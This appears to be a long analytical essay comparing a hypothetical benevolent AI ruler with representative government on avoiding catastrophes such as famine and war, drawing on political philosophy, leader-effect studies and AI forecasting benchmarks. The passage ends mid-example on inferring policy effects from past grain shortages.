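# Would a benevolent, highly capable AI ruler avoid political catastrophes as well as a representative system?

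## The question and the terms it uses

Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether the wisest people should rule. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds a new candidate, a machine that might one day judge public questions better than any human being. Much of the debate about such a machine concerns government in general. This report asks the narrower question of whether an AI ruler that also meant well would avoid wars, famines and collapses as reliably as a government that people elect and can remove.

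Suppose the harvest fails in the northern provinces of a country that exports grain. Export earnings pay for imported fuel and medicine, merchants have signed contracts, and nobody yet knows how large the shortfall is. The government can close the ports, keep them open, or wait a month for better figures. An AI ruler would have satellite images of the crop, prices from every market and a good model of how quickly traders start to hoard. It would choose the option it expected to leave people best off, and nobody could overturn its order. An elected cabinet would probably know less. Exporters would lobby it, northern legislators would protest, and it might well get the first decision wrong. But if people in the north began to go hungry, newspapers could report it, and voters there and elsewhere could vote the cabinet out.

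Those who favour the AI ruler emphasise the first difference, since better judgement should mean fewer grave mistakes. Their opponents emphasise the second, arguing that political disasters come mainly from excluding people from power and that even a competent, benevolent AI ruler would exclude everyone.

### The two systems

An AI ruler is an AI system that has final political authority and that the people it governs cannot remove or overrule. The comparison assumes that it is also competent and benevolent. Competence is the ability to foresee the effects of policies and choose those that serve a given aim. Benevolence is the aim of serving the good of everyone governed, and a ruler can have this aim without knowing what that good is. In the grain case, a benevolent ruler would still have to weigh deaths this winter against years of poorer clinics caused by lost export earnings, and forecasting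 skill cannot settle how to weigh them. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no established science for choosing which goal to optimise for in a society.

Nobody has built a benevolent, highly capable AI ruler, and assuming one is deliberately generous to AI rule. If such a ruler would still do worse than a representative system, one without those qualities would hardly do better. If such a ruler would do better, the practical question is whether anyone could build one and know that they had.

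A representative system is government by officials whom the governed elect and can remove, with free speech, a free press and courts. Existing systems fall short of this design in ways that matter for the comparison. In *The Perfect Politician*, the political philosopher Theodore Lechterman lists barriers to voting, regular threats to the integrity of elections, and powerful groups that influence which people or issues come to a vote. Many citizens see the shortfall too. The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people around the world about AI, found that 45.8% of respondents felt their opinion mattered "a little" or "not at all" in the venue most important to them.

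A fair comparison sets an ideal AI ruler against an ideal representative system, or a likely one against a likely one. Mixing the two levels favors whichever side is idealized, as when an ideal AI ruler is compared with an actual parliament. The historical record contains only existing governments, which may not match the ideal. A famine under an elected government therefore counts against the design of representative government only if the people who starved really could vote, publish and sue.

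Ruling also differs from advising in who has final authority. An AI that forecasts the northern shortage and recommends closing the ports is an adviser, as long as a minister can refuse. AI-assisted governance covers every arrangement in which AI informs, drafts or takes some public decisions while people keep final authority. Much of this already exists. Pournaras and colleagues note that AI helps governments allocate resources and increasingly informs the decisions of courts and bureaucracies. In practice, the line between ruling and advising can blur. A minister who signs whatever the system drafts, because nobody in the ministry can check it any longer, has formal authority but little real control.

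Some proposals fall between the two. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of the sample approved of a model that gave AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. Politicians who agree among themselves can always outvote the AI under this model, so it is still assistance. The same holds for AI candidates. Developers have put forward several, including SAM in New Zealand, Alisa in Russia and an "AI mayor" in Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo with 150,000 people. They received more media support than votes, and the AI mayor's support fell in later elections. Had it won, it would have been an official within a representative system, because the voters of Tama could have dismissed it at the next election. Lechterman doubts that a chatbot could do the job, since elected office involves bargaining with other officials, managing staff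 and meeting the people a policy affects, and a chatbot could do none of this without human supervision.

### What counts as a catastrophic decision

A catastrophic political decision is an act or omission of government that causes, or fails to stop, a very large harm. The philosopher David Estlund lists such harms in *Democratic Authority* (2008). His "primary bads" are war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. The name echoes John Rawls's "primary goods", the things people want whatever else they want. Primary bads are things people want to avoid whatever else they want. People who disagree about justice, religion and taxes can still agree that a famine is a disaster, so they can compare political systems by their record on famines without first agreeing on what a just society is.

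Estlund used the list to argue that democratic procedures do better than chance at avoiding the primary bads. He did not claim that they do better than every alternative. He also coined the word "epistocracy" for rule by those judged most likely to decide correctly, though he opposed such rule. Rule by an AI would be an extreme form of epistocracy.

The definition includes omissions because governments often do their worst damage by failing to act. During a drought, for example, letting food leave the ports while the north starves is a political decision. The list leaves out the loss of liberty, so a regime that kept its subjects fed, healthy and at peace for a century but gave them no liberty would score perfectly.

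A system can do better than its rival on average and still do worse at avoiding the worst outcomes. Let *e* be the chance that a system makes a grave mistake on a hard decision, and let *c* be the chance of correction, meaning that someone notices the mistake and reverses it before the harm becomes very large or permanent. The chance of a catastrophe is then

*e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose an AI ruler makes 2 grave mistakes in every 100 hard decisions, and half of them are corrected in time. An elected government makes 10, and 95% of them are corrected in time. If each uncorrected mistake leads to a catastrophe, the AI ruler makes fewer mistakes but causes twice as many catastrophes, one per 100 decisions rather than one per 200. The AI ruler can still do less harm on average. If a corrected mistake counts as 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe as 10, the AI ruler causes 11 units per 100 decisions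 and the elected government causes 14.5.

The ranking by average flips once a catastrophe does more than 17 times as much harm as a corrected mistake, and a famine or a genocide surely does. The usual measures of good government, such as growth, public satisfaction or the share of forecasts that came true, can still mislead people because they reflect almost entirely ordinary decisions. A catastrophe that comes once in several generations hardly affects them. Political collapse can also end the series of decisions, leaving no later good ones to make up for the loss.

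The formula is crude, and both sides can fairly object that it links each of them to only one variable. A ruler who fears dismissal may take more care, which lowers *e*, and a very competent ruler may catch its own errors, which raises *c*. The answer therefore depends on how large each effect is, even if AI judges better and voters can remove governments.

### From Plato's question to the algocrat

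Plato held in the *Republic* that the troubles of states would not end until philosophers became kings or kings became philosophers. He was answering the question of who should rule. Karl Popper, writing around the time of the Second World War, thought this was the wrong question. According to *Who Should Decide?* (2010), he argued in the seventh chapter of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that because it is hard to find a government whose goodness and wisdom people can rely on, they should set up institutions that stop bad governments from doing too much damage.

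Popper made this point repeatedly over decades. *Plato contra Popper on ‘Who should rule?’* reproduces a later passage in which he called checks and balances the fundamental problem of political theory and named "incompetent and dishonest rulers" as the ones to guard against. In a 1988 article, reprinted in The Economist's *From the archives*, he complained that even Plato's opponents still asked who should rule, and that Marx had only changed the candidates to workers and capitalists.

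Scholars have harshly criticized Popper's treatment of Plato. *Popper's Plato* cites the political theorist John Plamenatz, who found much of Popper's book "careless, confused, badly argued or unjust", but granted that it has probably shaped modern views of Plato's politics more than any other work. Popper's question can still be a good one even if he read Plato poorly. The hypothesis of a benevolent and competent AI is a more serious challenge to it, because Popper changed the question on the grounds that nobody can count on finding good and wise rulers. That reason no longer applies if we assume such a ruler. Popper's question still applies when a good and wise ruler is wrong about something and the people who notice first can do nothing, though with less force than it has against a tyrant or a fool.

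Lechterman describes the modern counterpart of the philosopher king, which he calls the algocrat. It would read and analyse all digitised content, from Confucius to medical databases and restaurant menus, and would have data on what citizens prefer. It would use its own view of justice and the common good to judge which preferences deserve weight and how to resolve conflicts between them, and would not be bound to carry them out.

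Lechterman sets this apart from two milder ideas. César Hidalgo, a physicist, proposed giving each citizen a personal bot that negotiates laws with everyone else's bots. Jamie Susskind imagined a "data democracy", which would infer the public's wishes from everyday data such as purchases, travel and searches. Both would tie policy to what people appear to want. In the grain case, a data democracy would probably detect the panic buying in the north, whereas the algocrat would decide whether the panic was reasonable. Lechterman defines the algocrat by where its judgements come from. The AI ruler in this comparison is similar, but its subjects also cannot dismiss it.

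Lechterman uses the algocrat to test what democracy is for. Instrumental reasons for democracy are based on its results. Democracies tend to respect rights, settle conflicts peacefully and achieve prosperity more reliably than other systems. An instrumentalist, who relies on these reasons alone, can object that present AI is biased and open to hacking or manipulation. But if engineers overcame those problems, Lechterman argues, a consistent instrumentalist would have to treat handing power to the algocrat as "a moral obligation". Some philosophers already accept that results can favour other systems. Arneson (2019) devotes part of an article to scenarios that "morally require nondemocracy".

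Non-instrumental reasons for democracy do not depend on its results. One argument is that unequal political power marks some people as wiser or worthier than others, and democracy avoids that ranking. Lechterman suspects that this argument is weaker against an AI ruler, since it would not live among its subjects or enjoy the social privileges of office. Another argument, based on self-rule, is that people who had no part in making their laws could reasonably feel alienated from the society those laws create, even if the laws served them well. Lechterman leaves open how much this should weigh against a large reduction in injustice.

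Whether an AI ruler would avoid catastrophes as well as a representative system is a question about results, so the answer depends on instrumental reasons. Non-instrumental reasons could still settle whether to accept such a ruler, and a person might knowingly run a somewhat higher risk of disaster in order to live under laws that citizens made. The complaint about shutting people out of power can be of either kind. Here it is the causal claim that powerlessness leads to disasters, and historical evidence can count for or against it.

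### Public support for AI in place of politicians

The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries for the ninth and most recent round of its Global Dialogues. Of these, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, close to the 37% in the organisation's earlier *How the World Lives with AI*. But when asked how they would most like community decisions handled, only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them, while 8.4% chose a human who does so and 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues and leaves the decision to them. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

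The 36.6% and the 3.7% come from different questions, one about national representatives and the other about community affairs, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. The sample came from an online recruitment platform, and 67% of respondents were under 35. The organisation says the survey is not nationally representative. Still, the answers suggest that many people distinguish good judgement from a right to rule, much as Estlund does.

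Other pollsters have found far more enthusiasm. In a spring 2026 survey of economically active Russians by SuperJob, a Russian recruitment service, 55% favoured replacing officials with AI and 54% favoured giving it some of the seats in parliament, according to Gazeta.Ru's *Каждый второй россиянин готов заменить чиновников искусственным интеллектом* (2026). Supporters mentioned corruption and fatigue. Opponents asked who would be jailed for fatal errors, and predicted that people with access to the settings would take the officials' place. In the United States, The Washington Times (2025) reported a Rasmussen poll for the Heartland Institute, a free-market advocacy group, that covered only likely voters aged 18 to 39. Asked a question that began "If AI continues to improve", 41% said they would let an advanced AI control most public policy decisions.

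Support drops when the question concerns a specific decision about a person. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults, in which fewer than one in ten would let AI make final decisions on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) similarly reports that citizens in a 2020 experiment in Germany consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions in public administration as illegitimate, and viewed AI that supported human officials more favorably.

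The figure that commentators quote most often dates from 2021, before all the experiments except the German one. IE University in Spain found that year that 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did more than 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. In the university's European survey of October 2025, *European Tech Insights 2025*, the question was about a boss instead of a member of parliament, and 90.3% of respondents preferred a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes to an AI boss that makes none.

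## The argument that a competent ruler makes fewer grave mistakes

People who board a ship want a captain who can navigate. A government's decisions can kill far more people than a captain's, yet voters don't have to know anything about economics, medicine or war to choose the people who make those decisions. The case for an AI ruler starts from that contrast and has four premises.

1. Many political catastrophes are mistakes, in which the people in charge misjudged what a policy would do.
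2. A ruler with better judgement makes such mistakes less often.
3. A highly capable AI would judge better than voters and their representatives.
4. Nothing that a country loses by handing power to the AI outweighs this gain.

If all four are true, a country would suffer fewer catastrophes under the AI ruler. The third is about machines, and only tests of AI judgement can support it. The other three are about politics, and philosophers and economists have argued over them with human rulers in mind.

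How much better the AI's judgement must be depends on the fourth premise. With *e* for the chance of a grave mistake and *c* for the chance of correcting it in time, the AI ruler causes fewer catastrophes only if

*e*(AI) / *e*(elected) < (1 − *c*(elected)) / (1 − *c*(AI)).

In the earlier invented example, an elected government corrects 95% of its grave mistakes and the AI ruler corrects half. The right-hand side is then 0.05 / 0.5, or one tenth, so the AI must make fewer than a tenth as many grave mistakes as the elected government to leave fewer uncorrected. If the AI could correct 90% of its own, it would need to make fewer than half as many.

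### Mistakes, crimes and bad incentives

Governments cause disasters by misjudging, but also by intending harm and by failing to act on what they know. A central bank that tightens credit in a recession, believing this will restore confidence, has made a mistake. Genocide is usually deliberate policy. And a better forecast would not change the vote of a legislator who knows that a vaccine stockpile is worth its price but opposes it because voters will notice the tax before the next election and the stockpile only in a pandemic.

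An AI ruler would presumably avoid the crimes too, because it faces no election and the comparison assumes that it is benevolent. But much of its advantage would then come from its aims and its security in office. If 40 of every 100 catastrophes were misjudgements and a better judge avoided three quarters of them, competence alone would prevent 30. The first premise is safe if it is only that many catastrophes are misjudgements, but it cannot support the stronger claim that political disasters are mostly a problem of intelligence.

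The second premise is close to true by definition if the decisions stay the same, but they may change. A ruler with good reason to trust its forecasts may attempt larger projects, such as moving a whole river valley's population ahead of a flood, and so make fewer but larger mistakes per decision. A single ruler also applies one model of the world everywhere, so a flaw in the AI's crop model would affect all fifty provinces in the same season. If fifty provincial governments estimated the harvest separately, some would probably get it right.

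### Brennan's case against incompetent voters

The philosopher Jason Brennan made the best-known recent attack on the competence of voters in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). He imagines three juries. One ignores the trial and convicts anyway, another convicts because of a bizarre conspiracy theory, and the third convicts a man for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that no government should knowingly enforce these verdicts, even if one happened to be correct, because the jurors reached them in an unacceptable way.

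Brennan derives a competence principle from these cases. He holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects greatly, if the body that decides to do so is incompetent or morally unreasonable, or makes the decision incompetently. Governments impose momentous decisions by force, and voters choose who governs, so he thinks the principle covers voters too. Each voter in an electorate of *n* people holds only 1/*n* of the power over everyone else, but Brennan asks what entitles an ignorant or bigoted neighbour to even that share. He would limit the vote to citizens who can show that they are competent, while keeping elections and the other institutions of a modern democracy.

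Brennan's gravest example of bad voting is German support for the National Socialists. He says any reasonably well-informed person could have foreseen much of what they did in office. But the party never won a majority in a free election, and President Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor on the advice of experienced politicians who thought they could control him. A test of political knowledge would not have excluded those politicians.

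Brennan's argument is mainly about what governments owe their citizens, and it would hold even if competent voters caused just as many disasters. He also expects restricted suffrage to bring better results, but admits that nobody knows this for sure.

Supporters of an AI ruler can borrow Brennan's principle, but they must apply it to each decision as well as to the body that decides. Brennan describes a jury that handles a run of cases well and then decides one irrationally, and he holds that the defendant in that case has no duty to accept the verdict. By the same reasoning, an AI ruler with an excellent record would have no authority over people it had harmed through a decision based on corrupted data. A court can overturn a tainted verdict, but nobody can overturn an AI ruler's order, so AI rule lacks a safeguard that Brennan's principle seems to require.

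### Voters and the risk of extinction

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, connect voters' failings to disasters more directly. They define an existential risk as a risk of permanently destroying humanity's ability to exercise a sense of justice and pursue its ideas of a good life. Extinction would do this, as would an irreversible worldwide tyranny. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the total risk over the next century is about 1 in 6.

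Most of these dangers are remote, individually improbable and technically complicated. Ord puts the chance of a catastrophic stellar explosion in the next century at one in a billion. Porter and Gibbons ask how well a political system makes informed, rational and far-sighted decisions in general, because nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to see which system handles it best.

Porter and Gibbons find three faults in democracies. First, voters are ignorant, which is reasonable because studying politics takes time and a single vote almost never changes the result. Second, for the same reason, voters lose little by believing whatever pleases them or their friends, a habit the economist Bryan Caplan calls rational irrationality. Politicians then have a motive to follow voters' errors. The third fault, and perhaps the most important in their view, is short-termism. Politicians win elections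 with benefits that voters can see and leave the burdens to later generations, who cannot punish them. Porter and Gibbons cite democracies' ineffective response to COVID-19, though they add that most existing non-democracies would also have been terribly underprepared for a much deadlier virus.

Porter and Gibbons are arguing against John Rawls, who held that justice requires equal political liberty, meaning one person, one vote and equal access to office. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it, or even which generation they belonged to. Porter and Gibbons answer that such people would worry a great deal about extinction and would know the general facts about voters, so they would have reason not to rule out every non-democratic system in advance. They compare democracy to a colt hobbling along with three legs in casts.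 A bettor who sees it has reason to doubt that it will win every race, even if he has not seen the other horses.

They recommend "political experimentalism", in which societies could try some liberal but non-democratic systems and compare the results. These systems might give more power to the better informed or choose legislators by lot. They doubt that democracy always does best, but they do not claim that it does worse than these alternatives.

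This falls well short of a case for an AI ruler. An experiment needs somebody who can end it, and an AI ruler's subjects by definition cannot end its rule. If the AI proved oppressive and spread its rule worldwide, the result would be one of the existential catastrophes that Porter and Gibbons want to prevent. They also insist on keeping Rawls's other requirements, including fair equality of opportunity, but no human could ever compete for the AI's post. An AI that governed one city for five years, and then lost its powers unless the residents renewed them, might count as a political experiment, but it would not be an AI ruler because its subjects could remove it.

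### Whether crowds make up for ignorant voters

Epistemic democrats, who defend democracy because it tends to reach good decisions, reply that a group can decide wisely even when its members are ignorant. Their oldest argument is a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of picking the better of two options, the majority picks it about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, this rises to about 99.9%. But if each voter has only a 45% chance, the majority of the 1,001 picks the worse option about 99.9% of the time.

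Porter and Gibbons think voters probably fall below the halfway mark on many important questions, and that real voters do not meet the theorem's other conditions either. They also think the best option is often missing from the ballot, and that usually no option on it addresses existential risk at all. Many epistemic democrats rely on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page to claim that a large and diverse group sometimes beats a small group of experts. Porter and Gibbons accept this claim, but only if the group's members have some minimum of competence. They are also unconvinced that voters can follow reliable parties and newspapers, because parties often pander, media outlets often mislead, and working out which ones to trust still takes effort that voters have little reason to make.

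Špecián, in *Democracy and Anthropic Risk*, takes political irrationality just as seriously but draws a more hopeful conclusion. He relies on Friedrich Hayek's argument that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people, so a central authority can reach only a small part of it. Markets and well-functioning elections can gather that knowledge. When many people vote, random errors cancel out, but systematic errors and votes cast to show loyalty to one's own side do not. Špecián thinks social media make both problems worse.

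Hayek's argument has less force against an AI than against the planners he had in mind. In the grain case, a ministry in the capital might not know which village stores were empty, while an AI with access to prices, satellite images and phone records might know before the villagers' representative did. The AI would still depend on what people chose to tell it, and a farmer who expects the government to requisition his grain has good reason to hide it.

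Both sides of this dispute ask whether voters can choose good policies, but voters need to know much less to correct a bad one. Someone who cannot explain how export controls work can still tell that there is no bread. This knowledge helps in a famine, which takes months to develop, but not against an engineered virus that kills most people before the next election. Porter and Gibbons's argument is therefore strongest for catastrophes that happen once and cannot be undone. A ruler's competence is also hardest to check for these catastrophes, because no ruler has a track record of preventing extinction.

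Another reply is that reform could fix democracy's faults. Porter and Gibbons consider constitutional clauses that protect future generations, officials who enforce those clauses, quotas for young legislators, extra weight for young people's votes, and chambers that are filled by lot or have a mandate to speak for the young. They suspect that without a remedy for ignorance, the clauses and the officials might only replace ignorant short-termism with ignorant long-termism. The quotas and weighted votes themselves violate equal political liberty. Porter and Gibbons prefer the chambers, because their members could question experts at length. But they note that the chambers would be mainly advisory, and that a chamber that screened out the most ignorant citizens might do better.

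Špecián finds more promise in such designs. He describes quadratic voting, in which each citizen receives a budget of credits and the number of votes they cast on a question equals the square root of the credits they spend on it. Four votes cost 16 credits and ten cost 100, so people can show how much they care without letting a small fanatical group take over. Dozens of similar proposals exist, but hardly any government has tried them. He suggests a "digital playground", an online space where groups could test new ways of making decisions together and where a failure would do little damage.

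Neither side has much evidence, since nobody has tried the reformed democracies or the liberal non-democracies. Porter and Gibbons accept that today's democracies perform better than today's non-democracies, most of which are authoritarian. They doubt that voting explains the difference, because many scholars credit liberal institutions instead, and they add that authoritarian regimes are poor evidence about untried liberal alternatives. That is a fair point, but the same reasoning applies to untried reforms of democracy.

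### Objections to epistocracy when the ruler is a machine

Philosophers have raised many objections to rule by the knowledgeable. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular ones do not apply when the ruler is an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any person or group of people. He seems to be right about several familiar objections, but others seem to still apply in a changed form.

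David Estlund objected to giving the knowledgeable more political power because educated voters come disproportionately from certain classes and races, and may share biases that do more harm than their education does good. An AI belongs to no class, though it may have absorbed the biases of the people whose writing it learned from. But Donahue assumes an AI that is right more often than everyone else together, so any bias it has must be too small to cancel its advantage. The objection therefore fails against Donahue's AI, but it would still apply to any real system that did not meet this assumption.

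Another worry is that those in power would rig the test of competence, as officials in the American South once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. AI rule requires no voter exam, but someone must still decide which AI is the most competent and what counts as a correct decision. A faction that controlled that choice would gain far more than by rigging a voter test. Some Russians who opposed replacing officials with AI had a similar fear about the people with access to its settings. This objection seems to me as strong against an AI ruler as against a human elite, at least until the AI is in place.

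One objection to epistocracy is that it ranks some citizens above others. As Lechterman suspected, this objection is weaker against an AI ruler, because an AI would put all its human subjects in the same position.

The hardest test for this argument is one that Brennan accepts even though it counts against his own proposal. Under what he calls the qualified acceptability requirement, any basis for distributing power must be justifiable to every qualified point of view. Reasonable people can dispute who the political experts are. An AI could narrow that dispute by making forecasts that anyone could check, and after enough accurate ones, perhaps only an unreasonable person would deny that it forecasts better. But its choice of aims can't be checked this way, so reasonable people who trusted its forecasts in the grain case could still reject its decision about the ports.

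Donahue thinks his own objection, the Collective Moral Achievement Objection, defeats every form of epistocracy. He argues that under rule by the most competent, a people as a whole lacks adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. On this kind of view, a nation whose citizens campaign against slavery and vote to abolish it has achieved something together. If a wise machine abolishes slavery for them, the slaves are just as free, but the nation has only received a benefit. Individuals could still be brave or generous under AI rule.

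This objection is non-instrumental, so it cannot show that an AI ruler would cause more famines or wars. It bears on the fourth premise only if "outweighs" covers losses other than catastrophes. Even then its weight is uncertain, because a people that can achieve something together can also do terrible things together, and the people who would die as a result might not agree that their compatriots' moral record makes up for their deaths.

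### What happens when a leader dies

The competence argument assumes that it matters a great deal who rules. Economists have tested this for growth, but a leader's effect is hard to isolate because leaders often lose power when the economy is doing badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. In data on 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, they found 77 such deaths, 57 of them with usable growth figures. For each of those 57, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

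If leaders made no difference, growth would change no more at these moments than at any other. Jones and Olken summarised the changes in a ratio, *J*, which equals 1 if leaders do not matter. If the qualities of successive leaders are unrelated, it works out as

*J* = 1 + *T*θ² / σ².

Here *T* is five years, σ is the normal variation in annual growth (6 percentage points in these countries), and θ is the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average. About one leader in six would be at least that good. Jones and Olken found a *J* of 1.312, which makes θ about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. Over twenty years that would leave people about a third richer. Chance could have produced a result this large about 6% of the time on one of their tests and about 2% on the other.

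The effect came from autocracies. *J* was 1.62 for the 29 autocrats, or 2.1 points of growth, and 1.00 for the 22 democratic leaders, which means no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effect was strong for the nine who ruled without political parties and undetectable for the fifteen whose countries had them. The groups are small, but the pattern suggests that a leader's quality matters most when the leader faces few constraints.

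In one of the more dramatic cases, Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by an average of 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. His successor, Joaquim Chissano, moved towards free markets, but also towards multi-party democracy and peace with the insurgents. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a change in how Mozambique was governed, and the statistics cannot separate that from the change of ruler.

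Jones and Olken also looked at war, which matters more here than growth. They found no unusual change in civil or foreign conflicts after leaders died, but they caution that wars are rare and their sample may have been too small to detect a change.

### How hard it is to pick a good ruler

In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to identify which leaders were good for economic growth. They adapted a method that economists use to rate teachers by their pupils' test scores. They compared growth under each leader with growth in the region in the same year and with growth under the country's other leaders. Because good luck can easily be mistaken for good policy, they then moved each estimate towards zero, and moved it further for leaders with short careers or volatile economies.

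Of 646 leaders who served at least three years, only 44 had an effect on growth that Easterly and Pennings could distinguish from zero. Seretse Khama of Botswana ranked first, and Raoul Cédras, the general who overthrew Haiti's first democratically elected president, ranked last. Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew was among the leaders with a positive effect. Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, was not, partly because growth in China is so volatile and was also high under most of its other leaders. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon rank among the worst, a result that reflects the method as well as their records.

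Easterly and Pennings also ran simulations in which they knew each leader's true quality. Judging leaders by average growth during their time in office gave a typical error of 3.22 percentage points, more than twice the 1.50 from assuming that all leaders were equally good. Their own method, the best of its kind, reduced the error to 1.28. A country that wants to choose its ruler by past performance therefore has very little reliable evidence. They also cite a study of satellite images of night-time lights which suggests that autocracies systematically overstate their growth, so an autocrat's record may be false as well.

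These results give less support than Jones and Olken's to the idea that leaders matter only in autocracies. The standard deviation of leader quality was 1.35 points in autocracies and countries in transition and 1.04 in established democracies, a gap that could be due to chance. But the year-to-year variation in growth that remained after allowing for differences between leaders and countries was 5.0 points in the first group and 2.6 in the second, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

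### Better rulers or tighter limits

So autocracies do show a wider spread of results, but it is much less clear that their rulers are the reason. The table uses estimates from Easterly and Pennings to calculate roughly what share of years would be slumps if growth followed a bell curve. A year counts as a slump if growth is at least five points below the regional norm.

| Country and leader | Years with a slump |
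|---|---|
| Autocracy or transition country, average leader | 16% |
| The same, leader one standard deviation better | 10% |
| The same, leader two standard deviations better | 6% |
| Established democracy, average leader | 3% |

The autocracy would need a leader more than three standard deviations above the mean to match the average democracy, and only about one leader in two thousand is that far above it. A better ruler helps, as the second premise of the competence argument implies, but the gap between democracies and autocracies is larger than the gap between a good human ruler and a mediocre one.

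This does not prove that elections or limits on power keep growth steady. Established democracies are richer than the other group and more alike, and wealth may explain much of their steadier growth. The calculation also includes a leader's effect on average growth but not on how steady it is, and a very competent ruler might be good at steadying an economy.

The data are weakest on catastrophes. Easterly and Pennings left out years in which income per person rose or fell by more than 40%, because a few extreme figures can distort the results and sources disagree widely about them. Some of the largest changes they excluded were in Iraq during the Gulf War, Rwanda during the 1994 genocide and Lebanon during its civil war.

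The evidence favours limiting the power of human rulers. Jones and Olken observe that democratic institutions might have prevented the disastrous policies of Machel or of Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe, but might equally have held back Lee or Deng. People would have reason to let a Deng rule without limits if they could reliably tell him from a Machel in advance, but they mostly cannot tell even afterwards. It therefore makes sense to give up some of the best outcomes to avoid the worst, since a decade of very fast growth does not make up for a famine.

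This reasoning might not apply to an AI ruler, for two reasons. The AI could be more competent than any leader in these samples, in which case their record would not limit what it could achieve. People could also test it before giving it power. Engineers could put an AI through the same simulated drought ten thousand times, whereas nobody can replay Khama's roughly fourteen years governing Botswana to separate his skill from his luck. Such testing would largely solve the problem of picking a good ruler, provided that the AI decided in office as it had in the simulations, and that the simulations included the kind of crisis that no government had yet faced.

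## How well AI systems judge in forecasts, crises and shared-resource tests

The third premise of the competence argument is that a highly capable AI would judge better than voters and their representatives. Nobody has tested this by letting an AI govern a country, but researchers have had AI systems forecast public events, play national leaders in simulated crises, and share a stock of fish or money that regrows only if its users leave enough behind. The systems do best at forecasting, and they do worse the more a test resembles governing.

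### Forecasting events

The best-known comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench. Both estimate the probability of events that have not happened yet, so no system can have seen the answers in training. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, some questions come from databases of prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts, and others from prediction platforms such as Polymarket. Each forecast gets a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

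The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people who stood out for accuracy in earlier tournaments. In October 2025 they were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, scoring 0.081 against its 0.101 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The median forecast from ordinary members of the public had already fallen behind AI models, dropping from second place a year earlier to 22nd.

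In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Failing to detect a difference in these tests doesn't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The comparison also relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

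On 5 September 2026, an AI for the first time won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times). A few weeks earlier, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, had warned that such tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests.

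Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck. A year earlier they had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Some critics doubt that the systems do their own forecasting. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result. But *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 ForecastBench entrants, found that none of them, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the market price they had received. This suggests that part of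 the AI's skill comes from prices that people set by betting, and an AI ruler would need those people to keep betting honestly on what its government was about to do.

The third premise still seems fairly secure for questions of this kind. Few ministers are superforecasters, so an AI that matches superforecasters probably forecasts better than most cabinets and nearly all voters.

### Forecasting what a policy will do

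A cabinet deciding whether to close the ports needs to know how many people in the north will go hungry if it closes them and how many if it does not. This is harder than forecasting whether people there will go hungry. The cabinet can take only one of the two options, so nobody can score the forecast for the other.

Records of past decisions can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose there have been 100 grain shortages, and governments closed the ports in half of them. Hunger followed 19 of the 50 closures, but only 12 of the 50 decisions to keep the ports open. A forecaster who learned only that the ports had closed would be right to put the chance of hunger at 38% rather than 24%. But governments mostly close ports when the harvest is very bad:

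| Shortage | Hunger after closing the ports | Hunger after keeping them open |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 18 of 30 (60%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Mild | 1 of 20 (5%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| All | 19 of 50 (38%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |

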